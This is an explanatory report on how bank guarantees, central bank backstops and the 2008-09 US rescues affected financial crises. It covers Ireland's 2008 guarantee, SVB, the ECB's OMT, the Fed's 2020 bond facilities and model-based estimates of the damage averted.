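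Ministers considered two main plans. One was to nationalize Anglo, and perhaps Irish Nationwide, a smaller property lender, while guaranteeing the other banks. Kevin Cardiff, a senior finance official, argued for this plan. The state's debt management agency also favoured nationalization, but its staff were not invited into the meeting. The other plan was to guarantee all six domestic banks and nationalize none. Brian Cowen, the prime minister, preferred this because a guarantee could have an end date, whereas nationalization would immediately put a bank's debts on the state's books.

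The central bank's draft announcement promised six months of cover for deposits and lending between banks. The final guarantee lasted two years and also covered several kinds of bonds, including some subordinated debt, whose holders normally take losses before other creditors. The cabinet approved it by telephone between about 1:20 and 1:50 a.m.

The regulator had assured the meeting that all six banks had enough capital. The chairman of Allied Irish Banks (AIB), who was there to ask for help, later testified that he had thought Irish Nationwide was "irretrievably broke". The bankers also objected to a line in the draft announcement that called every bank solvent, and officials removed it. Cardiff did not recall anyone on the government's side asking whether the banks would need capital from taxpayers.

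New money began to arrive immediately. Some of it probably came from banks the guarantee did not cover, since one of them, Ulster Bank, lost billions in deposits within weeks. The relief was short-lived. By January 2009 the guarantee was "just about" working as a way to attract funds from anyone but the European Central Bank, according to the Oireachtas Banking Inquiry's *Post-Guarantee Developments*.

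Late in 2008, independent valuers put the property behind some of the largest development loans at €19.6 billion, while the banks had put it at €27.4 billion. One official scenario put total loan losses at about €32 billion, but the state eventually had to invest €64.2 billion in the banks. Honohan, who became governor of the central bank in 2009, told the inquiry that the guarantee had also delayed restructuring. Closing a bank would have obliged the state to pay its guaranteed creditors at once, so the state waited until the guarantee expired in September 2010. Ireland needed an international bailout soon afterwards.

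The Comptroller and Auditor General's *Net cost of banking stabilisation measures* puts the net cost at €45.7 billion by the end of 2021, after counting fees, dividends, the state's remaining bank shares and the cost of servicing the debt. RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, reported that €37.3 billion of this came from the company that took over Anglo and Irish Nationwide. Western People's *Will PTSB sale leave taxpayers in profit after bailing out the banks?* calculates that the state will recover €30.7 billion from the surviving banks, more than the €29.3 billion it put in. But The Journal, an Irish news site, points out that such comparisons leave out interest on the money the state borrowed, which came to €7.1 billion for AIB alone by the end of 2021.

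The banks had made the bad loans before the guarantee, which mostly determined who would bear the losses, so the guarantee can't be blamed for the whole €45.7 billion. Nationalization might not have been much cheaper. The government's advisers at Merrill Lynch had outlined a state takeover of the two weakest banks that would also have protected depositors, senior creditors and the same class of subordinated debt. But because of the guarantee, Ireland certainly lost two years in which it could have closed or restructured the worst banks.

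Very little of the cost came from paying guaranteed creditors. When the state liquidated the successor to Anglo and Irish Nationwide in 2013, it paid €934 million to bondholders and €142 million to depositors under a later guarantee, according to The Irish Times' *State paid out €934m to IBRC bondholders on liquidation*. Most of the money went into the banks as capital. Cardiff had pointed out on the night that the state could not let a guaranteed bank fail and would have to cover any shortfall in its accounts.

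Nobody knows how much harm the guarantee prevented. Several of those involved told the inquiry that Anglo's failure would have caused runs on the other banks and perhaps stopped the payments system. They may well be right, but they were defending their own decisions.

### Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, 2023

The American authorities made a narrower promise in March 2023. Silicon Valley Bank had invested heavily in fixed-rate bonds, which lost value as interest rates rose. Most of its customers were companies with more than the insured limit of $250,000 in their accounts, so they had good reason to run when the bank sold bonds at a large loss. The bank failed within two days of the start of the run, and Signature Bank in New York failed soon afterwards.

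The FDIC would normally have insured only the first $250,000 of each customer's money, but the authorities used a legal exception to promise that every depositor at the two banks would be repaid in full. The Federal Reserve also opened the Bank Term Funding Program, which lent to other banks for up to a year and accepted government bonds as collateral at face value. A bank holding a $100 bond that would sell for only $85 could borrow $100 against it. This was more generous than Bagehot's rule of valuing collateral at normal-time prices, because higher interest rates had lowered the bond's price, which might stay low after the panic ended.

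Loans from the Federal Reserve's regular emergency window rose from $4.6 billion on 9 March to $152.9 billion on 15 March, and by May banks had borrowed $75.8 billion from the new program. First Republic, another large regional bank, still failed that month, but there was no general run. The promise to depositors, the loans and the official reassurances all came at about the same time, so it is hard to say which mattered most. The full guarantee formally covered only two banks that had already failed, but customers of other banks could take it as a hint that the government would probably do the same for them.

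Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt think the authorities set a bad precedent. They argue that the failed banks were insolvent, that the uninsured depositors had merely exposed the problem, and that large depositors will now take less care because they will expect the same treatment. This is a strong argument against permanently insuring all deposits, but a weaker one against the decision itself, which was meant to protect other banks. They cite research estimating that rising interest rates had reduced the market value of American banks by more than $2 trillion, so many banks could have been in trouble if their customers had run too.

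### Do guarantees cause the crises they cover?

Without insurance, a bank that makes risky loans has to pay depositors higher interest to keep their money. Insured depositors have little reason to ask how the bank uses their money, so it can take bigger risks without paying them more. Its shareholders keep the profits if the loans do well, and the insurer bears part of the loss if they fail.

The best-known evidence is a 2002 comparison of countries by Demirguc-Kunt and Enrica Detragiache, summarized in Anginer and Demirguc-Kunt's review. They found that explicit deposit insurance made a banking crisis more likely. Countries that insured deposits up to four times GDP per person were five times as likely to have a crisis as countries with a limit below GDP per person. The effect was smaller in countries with strong legal systems and good supervision. Since countries often adopt insurance when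 their banks are already in trouble, Demirguc-Kunt and Detragiache used adoption by neighbouring countries to help separate cause from effect. This works only if neighbours' decisions affect a country's banks solely through that country's own insurance, which is doubtful if banking trouble also crosses borders.

Studies of individual banks avoid some of these problems. After Bolivia introduced deposit insurance, its banks made riskier loans without paying more for their funds. German savings banks cut off credit to their riskiest borrowers when they lost their state guarantees after a lawsuit in 2001. When the United States raised its deposit insurance limit from $100,000 to $250,000 in 2008, the banks that gained the most coverage put more money into risky commercial property loans.

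Two studies of American banking history, however, found no increase in bank failures from deposit insurance. In the European Union, explicit insurance seems to have reduced risk-taking, perhaps because a written limit replaced a vague expectation that the state would rescue everybody. A study by Anginer, Demirguc-Kunt and Min Zhu found that generous insurance made banks riskier in normal years but safer during the global financial crisis, with a harmful effect overall. Supporters of insurance can also argue that governments can limit the damage by capping coverage, charging risky banks higher premiums and requiring more capital.

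These results may be compatible, because not every banking crisis involves a run. In the data of Jamilov and colleagues, only about half did. Deposit insurance could therefore make runs rarer while making crises caused by bad loans more common. Consistent with this, banking crises became much more frequent after 1980 without a matching rise in runs. But much else changed in banking over those decades, so the pattern isn't strong evidence that insurance was responsible.

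A blanket guarantee improvised overnight affects risk mainly later, when banks and large depositors plan for the next crisis. It can't have caused loans that banks made years earlier, unless the banks had expected the guarantee.

If guarantees encourage risk-taking, they help create some of the harm they prevent. Suppose that in the invented country from the start of the report, expecting a rescue doubles the chance of a crisis from 2% to 4% a year. Losses are given as shares of a year's output.

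| | Rescue expected and delivered | Rescue expected but missing | Rescue never expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss in a crisis | 10% | 40% | 20% |
| Chance of a crisis each year | 4% | 4% | 2% |
| Average loss per year | 0.4% | 1.6% | 0.4% |

Each rescue prevents a loss of 30% of output, so refusing to act once a crisis had begun would be a terrible mistake. Yet because the expectation of rescue increases risk, over the long run this country loses exactly as much as it would have if nobody had ever expected one. If the effect on risk were smaller, the guarantee would reduce long-run losses, and if it were larger, the guarantee would increase them. Research hasn't established which of these three cases is closest to the truth, and the answer probably depends on the quality of supervision.

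## Why do some announced backstops calm a crisis while barely being used?

A promise to buy a government's bonds, like a deposit guarantee, can stop a panic at no cost if people believe it. Governments usually repay old debt by selling new bonds, and lenders who fear a default demand more interest, which makes a default more likely.

Suppose a government has to refinance €100 of debt for a year. Next year it will be able to repay up to €110 in normal times but only €104 in a recession, which has a 10% chance of happening. If it defaults, lenders get back half of what it owes them. They want an average return of 2%, the same as they could earn on a safe bond.

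| | Lenders expect full repayment | Lenders expect a default in a recession |
|---|---|---|
| Interest rate | 2% | 7.4% |
| Amount owed next year | €102 | €107.40 |
| Normal year (€110 available) | Repays | Repays |
| Recession (€104 available) | Repays | Defaults |

Lenders' expectations prove correct in both columns, because those expectations determine how much the government owes. If a central bank promises to buy all the bonds at 3% unless someone offers better terms, the government will owe at most €103, which it can repay even in a recession. Lenders who understand this will compete to lend at 2%, and the central bank won't have to buy anything.

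For this to work, the central bank must be able to buy enough. If it bought only half the bonds and lenders still charged 7.4% on the rest, the government would owe about €105.20 and default in a recession anyway. The central bank also needs clear legal authority, or lenders will wonder whether someone will stop it. Lenders have to know the terms, such as the price the central bank will pay and whether it will insist on being repaid before them.

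Above all, a backstop can calm a crisis while barely being used only if the crisis comes more from lost confidence than from real losses. If the government could pay only €100 in a recession, it would default even on a 2% loan. Private lenders would want 7.4% whatever the central bank promised, so the central bank would have to buy all the bonds at 3% and would get back less than €98 on average.

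### The European Central Bank in 2012

Between 2010 and 2012, investors doubted whether several euro countries would repay their debts or even keep the euro. Yields, the annual return a buyer gets at a bond's current price, rose sharply. Two-year yields in Italy and Spain peaked at around 7% in autumn 2011 (Krishnamurthy, Nagel and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2017, *ECB Policies Involving Government Bond Purchases*). The European Central Bank (ECB) was already buying bonds and at one point held almost €220 billion of them, but it had never announced how much it would buy.

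In late July 2012 Spain's ten-year yield was above 7%. On 26 July Mario Draghi, the ECB's president, said the ECB would do "whatever it takes" within its mandate to preserve the euro. On 2 August the ECB said it might buy as many bonds as its objective required, and on 6 September it published the terms of a new programme, Outright Monetary Transactions (OMT).

The ECB's *Technical features of Outright Monetary Transactions* (2012) set no advance limit on the size of purchases. The ECB would buy only bonds issued by countries that had accepted the conditions of a European aid programme, concentrating on bonds with one to three years left to run. It also agreed to rank equally with other creditors; otherwise, each purchase would have left private investors to bear more of any loss.

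The ECB has never bought a bond under the programme, but two-year yields in Italy and Spain fell by a total of about 2 percentage points in the days around the three announcements. Spain's ten-year yield was below 6% the day after the last announcement.

Krishnamurthy and colleagues tried to establish which fears had eased. Italy, Spain and Portugal had also issued dollar bonds under foreign law, which they could not convert into a new national currency. Yields on these bonds therefore reflected the fear of default but not the fear of a euro exit. They measured the fear of exit using the bonds and default insurance of relatively safe companies, such as the Italian energy firm ENI, since a new currency would have applied to company debts too. They attributed the rest of the change in government bond yields to poorly functioning markets, in which too few investors were willing or able to buy.

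On average, less fear of default explained 37% of the fall in yields, less fear of exit 13%, and the change in market conditions 50%. These figures combine OMT with the ECB's earlier purchases. Draghi had presented OMT mainly as a way to reduce the fear of exit, but in Italy that fear seems to have played almost no part. Some of the 50% may reflect investors buying bonds they expected the ECB to buy, rather than a market returning to normal.

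Bocola and Dovis (2019), in *Self-Fulfilling Debt Crises*, are more sceptical that panic was the main problem. They studied a slightly different danger, in which lenders refuse to buy new bonds because they expect a default, and the government defaults because it can't repay the old ones from taxes. A government worried about this should borrow for longer periods, so that less debt falls due at once. But the average maturity of Italy's debt fell by 0.2 years in 2011. Bocola and Dovis conclude that fear of such a refusal explained only 13% of the extra interest Italy paid, compared with a safe borrower, between 2008 and 2012. They attribute most of the rest to recession and debt.

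That 13% probably understates how much a lasting promise could achieve, because it covers only the risk of a refusal in the next period of Bocola and Dovis's model. When they removed the risk from all future periods, the spread fell by 1.69 points, then returned to its old level as Italy's economy got worse. The actual spread was 2.15 points lower by mid-2013, so they infer that investors also expected future bailouts. But their model can't explain the sharp jump in spreads in late 2011, and it leaves out the feedback through interest costs in the example above. OMT probably worked partly by stopping a panic and partly by shifting some of the risk of default to the rest of the euro area.

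### The Federal Reserve in 2020

The pandemic caused a similar fear in the corporate bond market. *The Primary and Secondary Corporate Credit Facilities* (Boyarchenko, Cox and colleagues, 2022) reports that spreads on bonds rated BBB rose by 3.7 percentage points between 20 February and 21 March 2020. BBB is the lowest group of ratings that counts as investment-grade, meaning relatively safe. Companies that could not sell new bonds might have been unable to repay their old ones.

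The Federal Reserve had never bought company bonds before. On 23 March it announced one facility to buy existing bonds from investors and another to buy new bonds directly from companies. The terms it issued on 9 April allowed the two facilities to buy up to $750 billion in total (Federal Reserve, 2020), but they ended up buying $14 billion.

| Date in 2020 | Step | What happened in the market |
|---|---|---|
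| 23 March | The Fed announced both facilities | Within a week, spreads fell by about 1.1 points on bonds rated A or higher and 1.5 points on BBB bonds |
| 9 April | It enlarged them and admitted some riskier bonds | Investment-grade spreads made little further progress until May |
| 12 May | It began buying funds that hold company bonds | Spreads fell further, and riskier companies sold many more new bonds |
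| 16 June | It began buying individual bonds | Purchases soon slowed to about $20 million a day |
| 29 June | It opened the facility for new bonds | No company ever used it |
| 19 November | The Treasury announced that both would close at the end of the year | Spreads did not appear to rise |

On the day the Fed's purchases began, the U.S. Treasury (2020) already claimed a "dramatic improvement" since the March announcement. But the pause in April and May suggests that a promise to buy may need some visible action to keep working. Dealers that did not belong to banks returned to the riskier bonds only after the Fed started buying.

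The facilities can't be credited with the whole recovery, because the Fed announced several other measures at around the same time and Congress approved about $3 trillion of spending in the first half of the year. Still, *Whatever It Takes?* (Haddad, Moreira and Muir, 2025) reports that shares and riskier bonds did not react to the announcement of 23 March, so general relief among investors is unlikely to explain why investment-grade bonds rose.

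Haddad and colleagues also estimated what investors thought the Fed had promised. They used options, which are contracts whose value depends on a future price. Some options pay out only if the price falls a long way, so their cost indicates how much investors fear such a fall. From the prices of options on a bond fund just before and just after the announcement, they worked out the odds that investors gave, at each time, to each possible fund price three months later. They then calculated how much support in each case would turn the old odds into the new ones.

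Investors expected the Fed to raise bond prices by about 35% if they would otherwise have fallen by 30%, leaving them 5.5% down. If prices would have risen by 10% anyway, investors expected the Fed to add just 1%. This extra help in bad scenarios accounts for 53% of the rise in prices on the day. Under one assumption about how strongly purchases move prices, investors expected the Fed to buy $500 billion of bonds in the bad scenario and $16 billion in the good one. The Fed actually bought close to $16 billion.

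The same method, applied to the ECB using options on European shares, suggests that the details of a backstop matter. Extra help in bad scenarios explains 9% of the market's reaction to Draghi's July speech, but 37% of its reaction in August, when the ECB began to describe an actual programme.

### Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac in 2008

The US Treasury's July 2008 promise to support Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac failed within weeks. The two were shareholder-owned companies, set up by Congress, that owned or guaranteed about $5 trillion of American mortgages. Their shares fell as house prices did. Henry Paulson, the Treasury secretary, asked Congress for authority to buy their debt and shares without a fixed limit. He told senators that if people know you have a "bazooka", you may never have to take it out.

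The authority became law on 30 July. On 7 September the government took control of both companies.

The Treasury had plenty of money and clear legal authority, but the companies' losses were real. Their capital was less than 2% of the mortgages they owned or guaranteed, so even small losses on those mortgages could wipe it out. They eventually needed about $190 billion from the Treasury. A promise of support could not have made homeowners repay their mortgages, just as it could not have helped the government in the earlier example that could pay only €100 in a recession.

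The terms were also unknown, because the law left the Treasury to decide later what it would buy and at what price. The companies' lenders could hope for full repayment, but shareholders had reason to fear that a rescue would leave their shares almost worthless. Private investors therefore had good reason not to put in the new money the companies needed to avoid a rescue. The fear proved justified in September, when the Treasury took the right to buy 79.9% of each company for almost nothing.

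A more recent promise, to Argentina, had mixed results. In September 2025, with the peso under pressure before a midterm election, the US Treasury said it was ready to do what was needed to support the country. The peso and Argentine bonds rose, but selling soon resumed. In October the Treasury agreed to a $20 billion currency swap, in effect a loan of dollars against pesos, and also bought pesos. The pressure eased after the government did well in the election on 26 October. Investors had apparently feared a change of economic policy, which US support could not prevent.

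### How much damage does an unused promise prevent?

The amount spent is a poor measure of the damage avoided, since by that measure OMT prevented none. Market prices give a rough alternative. Krishnamurthy and colleagues added up the gains in bonds and shares after the ECB announced OMT and its earlier purchases. They estimated the benefits at around €1 trillion and the cost to taxpayers in the stronger euro countries at no more than €275 billion. Shares in companies outside finance also rose strongly, which suggests that investors expected a healthier economy as well as a transfer to bondholders.

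In the United States, the Fed's announcement raised the value of company bonds by $500 billion to $1 trillion, and the Fed then bought $14 billion of them. Investors were also valuing purchases that the Fed turned out not to need, so dividing the gain by the actual purchases doesn't show that each dollar prevented at least $35 of losses. If there had been a 20% chance that the Fed would have to buy $500 billion of bonds and lose a tenth of the money, the promise would have had an expected cost of $10 billion, even if the Fed ended up buying nothing.

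Boyarchenko and colleagues found 358 listed companies with bonds due in 2020 or 2021. If none had been able to refinance, companies employing more than 21 million people in total could have gone bankrupt. This is an extreme case, since many would probably have found money elsewhere. The research they cite also estimates that bankruptcy destroys only about 10% of a company's value.

An estimate also depends on an assumption about how long the panic would have lasted without the promise, which nobody can observe once the promise is announced. In the example at the start, the promise spares the government €5.40 in interest and a 10% risk of default if lenders would otherwise have stayed afraid, but it spares the government nothing if they would have calmed down by themselves.

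### Expecting the next rescue

Before April 2020, options protecting against a crash in company bonds usually became more expensive when options protecting against a stock market crash did. Haddad and colleagues found that this link then disappeared. Spreads on investment-grade bonds also fell below the level that share options implied. Investors seem to have expected the Fed to step in again, although the data end in 2021 and cover an unusual period. Congress has since banned the Fed from reopening the facilities in the same form, but Boyarchenko and colleagues think investors may expect them back anyway.

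Such expectations make borrowing cheaper and can encourage too much of it. The Fed tried to limit this by mainly helping companies that had been investment-grade before the pandemic. The ECB's conditions mattered for the same reason. In Bocola and Dovis's model, a government with a guaranteed minimum price for its bonds has an incentive to borrow more, so the central bank must combine the guarantee with a limit on debt.

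Later rescues can also look weaker than they are because investors already expect them. By March 2020 investors were used to the Fed buying government bonds in a crisis, and its new purchases moved yields far less, relative to their size, than its purchases in 2008–09. Haddad and colleagues think this was because bond prices already included the expected help. If so, the small reaction is a poor guide to how far prices would have fallen if the Fed had done nothing.

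## How much damage did the 2008–09 US interventions avert?

By autumn 2008 several of the largest American financial firms had lost so much on mortgages that neither promises nor loans could restore confidence in them. Over the next eight months the government bought shares in hundreds of banks, guaranteed bank debts and tested how much more the biggest banks could lose, while Congress cut taxes and raised spending. GDP fell by about 4% from its peak. The best-known estimate, which comes from a single model, is that it would otherwise have fallen by about 14%. Other evidence suggests a smaller but still large effect.

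### From Lehman to the stress tests

In March 2008 the Federal Reserve helped JPMorgan Chase take over Bear Stearns, a failing investment bank, and Bear's creditors were repaid in full. In September the authorities let Lehman Brothers, another investment bank, go bankrupt. The Fed's stated reason was that Lehman didn't have enough collateral for a loan. Creditors of other firms could no longer tell whether the government would protect them, and banks largely stopped lending to one another.

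| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 15 September 2008 | Lehman files for bankruptcy |
| 16 September | The government rescues AIG, a large insurer |
| 3 October | Congress approves the Troubled Asset Relief Program (TARP), worth up to $700 billion, having first voted it down |
| 13–14 October | The Treasury announces that it will put $125 billion of capital into nine large banks, and the FDIC guarantees new bank debt for a fee |
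| December and January | Citigroup and Bank of America each get another $20 billion |
| February 2009 | Congress passes a stimulus of about $830 billion, and regulators announce stress tests of the largest banks |
| 7 May | Regulators publish the results |

The Treasury had asked for the TARP money to buy bad mortgage assets from banks. But a bank that sells a loan for what it is worth swaps one asset for another and its equity stays the same, so the plan would have strengthened banks only if the government overpaid. Calomiris and Khan (2015), in *An Assessment of TARP Assistance to Financial Institutions*, add that nobody could establish fair prices for the assets, and that the law required the Treasury both to help homeowners as much as possible and to protect taxpayers. The Treasury bought shares instead, and by the end of 2009 it had put $205 billion into 707 institutions.

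In the stress tests, regulators estimated what 19 large banks would lose in a severe recession. Ten of them needed a total of about $75 billion in additional capital. They had six months to raise it from private investors, and the Treasury promised to supply whatever they couldn't raise, but it never had to supply anything under this promise. Calomiris and Khan think the promise also made the tests more credible, because regulators could admit that a bank was short of capital without frightening its creditors.

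### What new capital does that a loan cannot

Suppose a bank has €100 of assets and €92 of debts, and its regulator requires equity of at least 8% of assets. It then loses €4 on bad loans.

| | After the loss | With a €4 loan | With €4 of new capital | No help, after shrinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assets | €96 | €100 | €100 | €50 |
| Debts | €92 | €96 | €92 | €46 |
| Equity | €4 | €4 | €8 | €4 |
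| Equity as a share of assets | 4.2% | 4% | 8% | 8% |

The loan gives the bank cash but makes its capital ratio slightly worse. If nobody supplies capital, the bank can meet the requirement only by selling or calling in €46 of loans to pay off debts. So €4 of capital can prevent a €46 cut in lending. The real effect would be smaller if the bank could rebuild its capital slowly out of profits, and larger if it had to sell its loans at a discount because many banks were shrinking at once.

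Calomiris and Khan point out that a secured loan from the central bank can start a run, because the central bank takes the best assets as collateral and leaves depositors relying on the worst ones. New shares make a run less likely, because shareholders lose their money before depositors do. TARP mostly used preferred shares, which pay a fixed dividend and rank between deposits and ordinary shares. A bank that misses the dividend doesn't have to close.

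Private investors often refuse to supply the capital. If the bank in the example had lost €14, it would have €86 of assets against €92 of debts. An investor who put in €10 for the whole bank would own equity worth €4, because the other €6 would cover the shortfall on the bank's debts. Economists call this debt overhang. A government may accept the €6 loss if the bank's failure would cost the country more.

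The Treasury's terms were generous to the banks. The preferred shares it bought paid 5% a year, rising to 9% after five years. It also received warrants (rights to buy ordinary shares later at a fixed price) for an amount equal to 15% of its investment. Three weeks earlier, Warren Buffett had bought $5 billion of preferred shares in Goldman Sachs that paid 10%, with warrants for the full amount. All the large banks took the government's money, partly because Treasury Secretary Paulson pressed them to. Citigroup was still so weak in 2009 that the Treasury exchanged $25 billion of its preferred shares for ordinary ones, giving up its right to be paid before ordinary shareholders.

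In the first quarter of 2009, the average capital ratio rose by 3 percentage points at bank groups that received Treasury capital and by 0.4 points at others. Research reviewed in *Evidence on Outcomes* (Liang, McConnell and Swagel, 2018) found that banks used about a third of the money for new loans, and that places whose banks received more of it gained more jobs and had fewer bankruptcies. But the Treasury chose which banks got the money. It turned away the weakest applicants, and banks with a director who had worked at the Treasury or a regulator were about 9 percentage points more likely to get approval.

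### Blinder and Zandi's simulation

The economists Alan Blinder and Mark Zandi estimated the effect of the whole response in *The Financial Crisis* (2015), a paper from the Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a Washington research group. They ran simulations on the Moody's Analytics model of the American economy, a large set of equations based on past data.

Banks affect the rest of the model through their capital and through investors' fear. Loan losses lower the banks' capital ratio, while profits and government share purchases raise it. When the ratio is low, banks lend less readily, so companies invest less and fewer people buy homes. The model measures fear with a version of the VIX, an index of how widely investors expect share prices to swing. The index rises when banks have less capital or when their risks of default become more closely linked. A higher index raises the interest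 rate that banks charge each other, which raises other interest rates. A separate term for the Fed's emergency lending and the FDIC's debt guarantee lowers the rate between banks.

The evidence behind these equations is fairly thin. The capital equation uses 57 quarters of data from a period with only one banking crisis, and the fear equation explains 38% of the variation in the index. In the published appendix, three terms in the equation for the interest rate between banks have exactly the same standard errors (a measure of statistical uncertainty) as three terms in the capital equation. This is presumably a copying mistake, but it prevents readers from checking how strongly the data support the link between fear and interest rates.

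In Blinder and Zandi's "no policy response" scenario, tax bills still fall and unemployment benefits still rise automatically as the economy shrinks, and the Fed still cuts its overnight interest rate to almost zero. The scenario leaves out the emergency lending, the Fed's bond purchases, the debt guarantees, TARP, the stress tests, the rescue of the car industry and the stimulus. Blinder and Zandi also ran scenarios that left out only the stimulus or only the financial measures.

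| | Actual | No extraordinary measures | No stimulus | No financial measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fall in GDP, peak to trough | about 4% | nearly 14% | almost 6% | 6.5% |
| Peak unemployment | 10% | just under 16% | almost 11% | nearly 12.5% |
| Jobs lost | about 8.5 million | over 17 million | almost 11 million | over 12.5 million |

In the scenario with no extraordinary measures, the economy shrinks for more than three years, more than twice as long as it actually did. The government saves the cost of the rescue but loses so much tax revenue that its deficit peaks at more than 20% of GDP, about double the actual peak. In mid-2015, GDP is still about $800 billion below its actual level.

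### Why the parts don't add up to the whole

In 2011 GDP was 16% higher than in the scenario with no extraordinary measures, about 3% higher than in the one without the stimulus, and about 6% higher than in the one without the financial measures. Blinder and Zandi argue that the combined effect is larger than the sum of the two separate effects because policies reinforce each other. A tax credit for home buyers, for example, supports house prices, so fewer borrowers default and banks keep more capital to lend against.

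Such links probably exist, but they can't explain the difference, because each of the two smaller figures measures the effect of removing one package and keeping the other. If each package had needed the other to work, removing either would have done most of the damage of removing both. In the simulations, removing one package deepened the recession by only 2 to 2.5 percentage points, while removing both deepened it by nearly 10, so either package could largely substitute for the other.

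One reason is that stimulus has more effect in a deep slump. In the model, an extra dollar of infrastructure spending raises GDP by $1.57 when the economy is as weak as in early 2009, but by only $0.86 in the healthier economy of 2015. So if the banks had been left to collapse, the stimulus would have raised GDP by more than it did.

How much damage the financial measures prevented therefore depends on whether Congress would have passed the stimulus without them. They kept GDP from falling about another 2.5 percentage points if it would have, and about another 8 if it wouldn't. The larger figure is the one to use for estimating what happens when there is no rescue of any kind.

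### Taylor's and Baker's objections

John Taylor, an economist at Stanford, criticized an earlier version of the study in *More on the Blinder-Zandi Working Paper on the Crisis* (Economics One, 2010). He mainly objected that Blinder and Zandi ran the policies through a model and reported the result without looking at what actually happened. Older Keynesian models like theirs show large effects from stimulus, while newer ones show small effects, so the estimate depends largely on which model is used.

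Blinder and Zandi accept that they could have produced their estimates before the stimulus began. They reply that most later studies comparing states that received different amounts of stimulus money found roughly as many extra jobs as models like theirs predict. One study found few or no extra private jobs. Their reply is a reasonable defence of the stimulus estimates, but it doesn't support their estimates for the bank rescue, where the model's results are least certain.

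Estimates from other models are much smaller. Faria-e-Castro (2024), in *Fiscal Multipliers and Financial Crises*, found that consumption would have fallen by one-third more without the government's fiscal response, including its purchases of bank shares. Marco Del Negro and colleagues (reviewed by Liang and colleagues) estimated that GDP would have fallen by about 30% more without the Fed's emergency lending programmes, which means a fall of a little over 5% instead of the actual fall of about 4%. But each study removes only part of the response, and Blinder and Zandi's results suggest that removing all of it would do far more damage than removing one part.

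Taylor also argues that the government caused some of the panic it later stopped. In *Economic Policy and the Financial Crisis*, Taylor (2009) tracked the gap between the rate banks charged each other for three-month loans and the overnight rate that markets expected the Fed to set. In the year before Lehman failed, the gap was usually between 0.5 and 1 percentage point. It rose slightly on the day of the bankruptcy, dipped the next day and ended the week not far outside its usual range. It rose steeply after 23 September, when Paulson and Ben Bernanke, the Fed's chair, asked senators for $700 billion with a draft law two and a half pages long, and reached 3.5 points within three weeks. Taylor concludes that the government's unpredictability did more harm than Lehman's failure.

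The timing fits this explanation, but it also fits a run that took a week or two to spread. In *Paulson's Gift*, Veronesi and Zingales (2009) report that prices of default insurance suggest investors began to fear a run on Goldman Sachs as soon as Lehman failed. Blinder and Zandi agree with Taylor that treating Bear Stearns and Lehman so differently was a serious mistake. If it was, consistent policy would have prevented some of the damage that the rescue later averted. That would reduce the credit officials deserve, but it wouldn't change how bad things would have become if they had stopped acting in October.

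The economist Dean Baker (2010) objects to comparing the rescue with a government that does nothing, because the government had other options. He argues that it could have let the biggest banks go bankrupt, had the FDIC take over their deposit-taking businesses, and then had the Fed lend freely. Capital & Main, a news site, makes a similar argument using Argentina, whose banks shut down in December 2001. The economy shrank rapidly for about three months and then stabilized. Argentina is a weak comparison because a smaller country can recover by selling to a healthy world economy, and most rich countries were in recession in 2009.

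Blinder and Zandi admit it is hard to imagine officials doing nothing in such a slump, but they say many critics wanted that. Baker is surely right that 14% is too high as a forecast of what would have happened if Congress had rejected TARP for good. But Baker's alternative is also a huge state rescue, so it bears on whether TARP was the best kind of rescue rather than on how much harm a crisis does when no rescuer exists.

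### What investors thought the bank rescue was worth

Market prices provide evidence that doesn't depend on a model of the whole economy. Veronesi and Zingales measured how the value of ten large banks changed between Friday 10 October, before the government announced its capital purchases and debt guarantee, and the following Tuesday. They used share prices, and calculated the value of each bank's debts from the price of insurance against its default. To remove the effect of other news, they subtracted the change at GE Capital, a large lender that was not a bank.

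The plan raised the banks' value by $130 billion, and bondholders received most of the gain. Taxpayers paid $125 billion for shares and warrants worth between $89 billion and $112 billion. After adding the debt guarantee and some smaller items, Veronesi and Zingales put the cost to taxpayers at $21 billion to $44 billion, which leaves a net gain of $86 billion to $109 billion.

They also looked for signs of a run. An ordinary bank is less likely to default in the coming year than in the year after, because more can go wrong as time passes. A bank facing a run is in the most danger immediately. So they took each bank's chance of default in the first year and subtracted its chance in the second, assuming it survived the first. Banks with higher scores tended to gain more from the plan, with a correlation of 0.96, although they had data for only eight banks. Citigroup and the three former investment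 banks gained the most, while the relatively healthy JPMorgan Chase lost value. This is what one would expect if the plan created value by stopping runs.

The net figure is uncertain. The first draft of *Paulson's Gift* (Veronesi and Zingales 2008), from November 2008, estimated a gain of $133 billion and a cost of $112 billion to $135 billion, and concluded that the plan created no value. In the later version, the estimated gain barely changed, but the estimated cost fell by about $90 billion. Calomiris and Khan argue that even the later version understates the cost, because investors could already guess that the government would give the weakest banks more help if they needed it, as it soon did.

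The study also leaves out any benefit to the rest of the economy. If the plan also made GE Capital safer, subtracting GE Capital's gain removes part of the plan's effect. The estimate of $86 billion to $109 billion is therefore evidence that the rescue did more than move money from taxpayers to banks, but it doesn't measure the jobs or output the rescue saved.

### The United States compared with other banking crises

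Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff studied 100 banking crises between 1850 and 2009, of which 63 were in advanced economies. Liang and colleagues set their averages for the advanced economies beside the American figures:

| GDP per person | Average of 63 crises | United States after 2007 |
|---|---|---|
| Fall from peak to trough | 9.6% | 5.5% |
| Length of the fall | 2.9 years | 1.5 years |
| Time until it regained its old peak | 7.3 years | under 6 years |

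The American fall is larger here than the 4% given earlier because the population was growing. The difference of about 4 points could understate the effect of the rescue, because governments intervened in many of the other crises as well and the average loss without a rescue may have been higher. It could also overstate the effect, because the United States may have done better for reasons unrelated to its policies.

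Christina and David Romer addressed part of this problem by measuring how severe each crisis was. They read reports on 24 rich countries from 1967 to 2012 and scored how hard it had become to borrow. In late 2008 the United States had the highest score in the sample, but by early 2011 its score was back to zero. After two years, US output matched what the country's earlier growth and credit stress would predict, and after four years it was clearly higher. Output was about 10% below the prediction in Italy, Portugal and Spain, and 30% below in Greece. The Romers credit the size and breadth of the American response for the quick fall in stress. That seems likely, though their comparison can't rule out other explanations, such as the troubles of the euro. Liang, McConnell and Swagel reach the same conclusion from this and other research, but all three worked for the Treasury or the Fed during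 the crisis.

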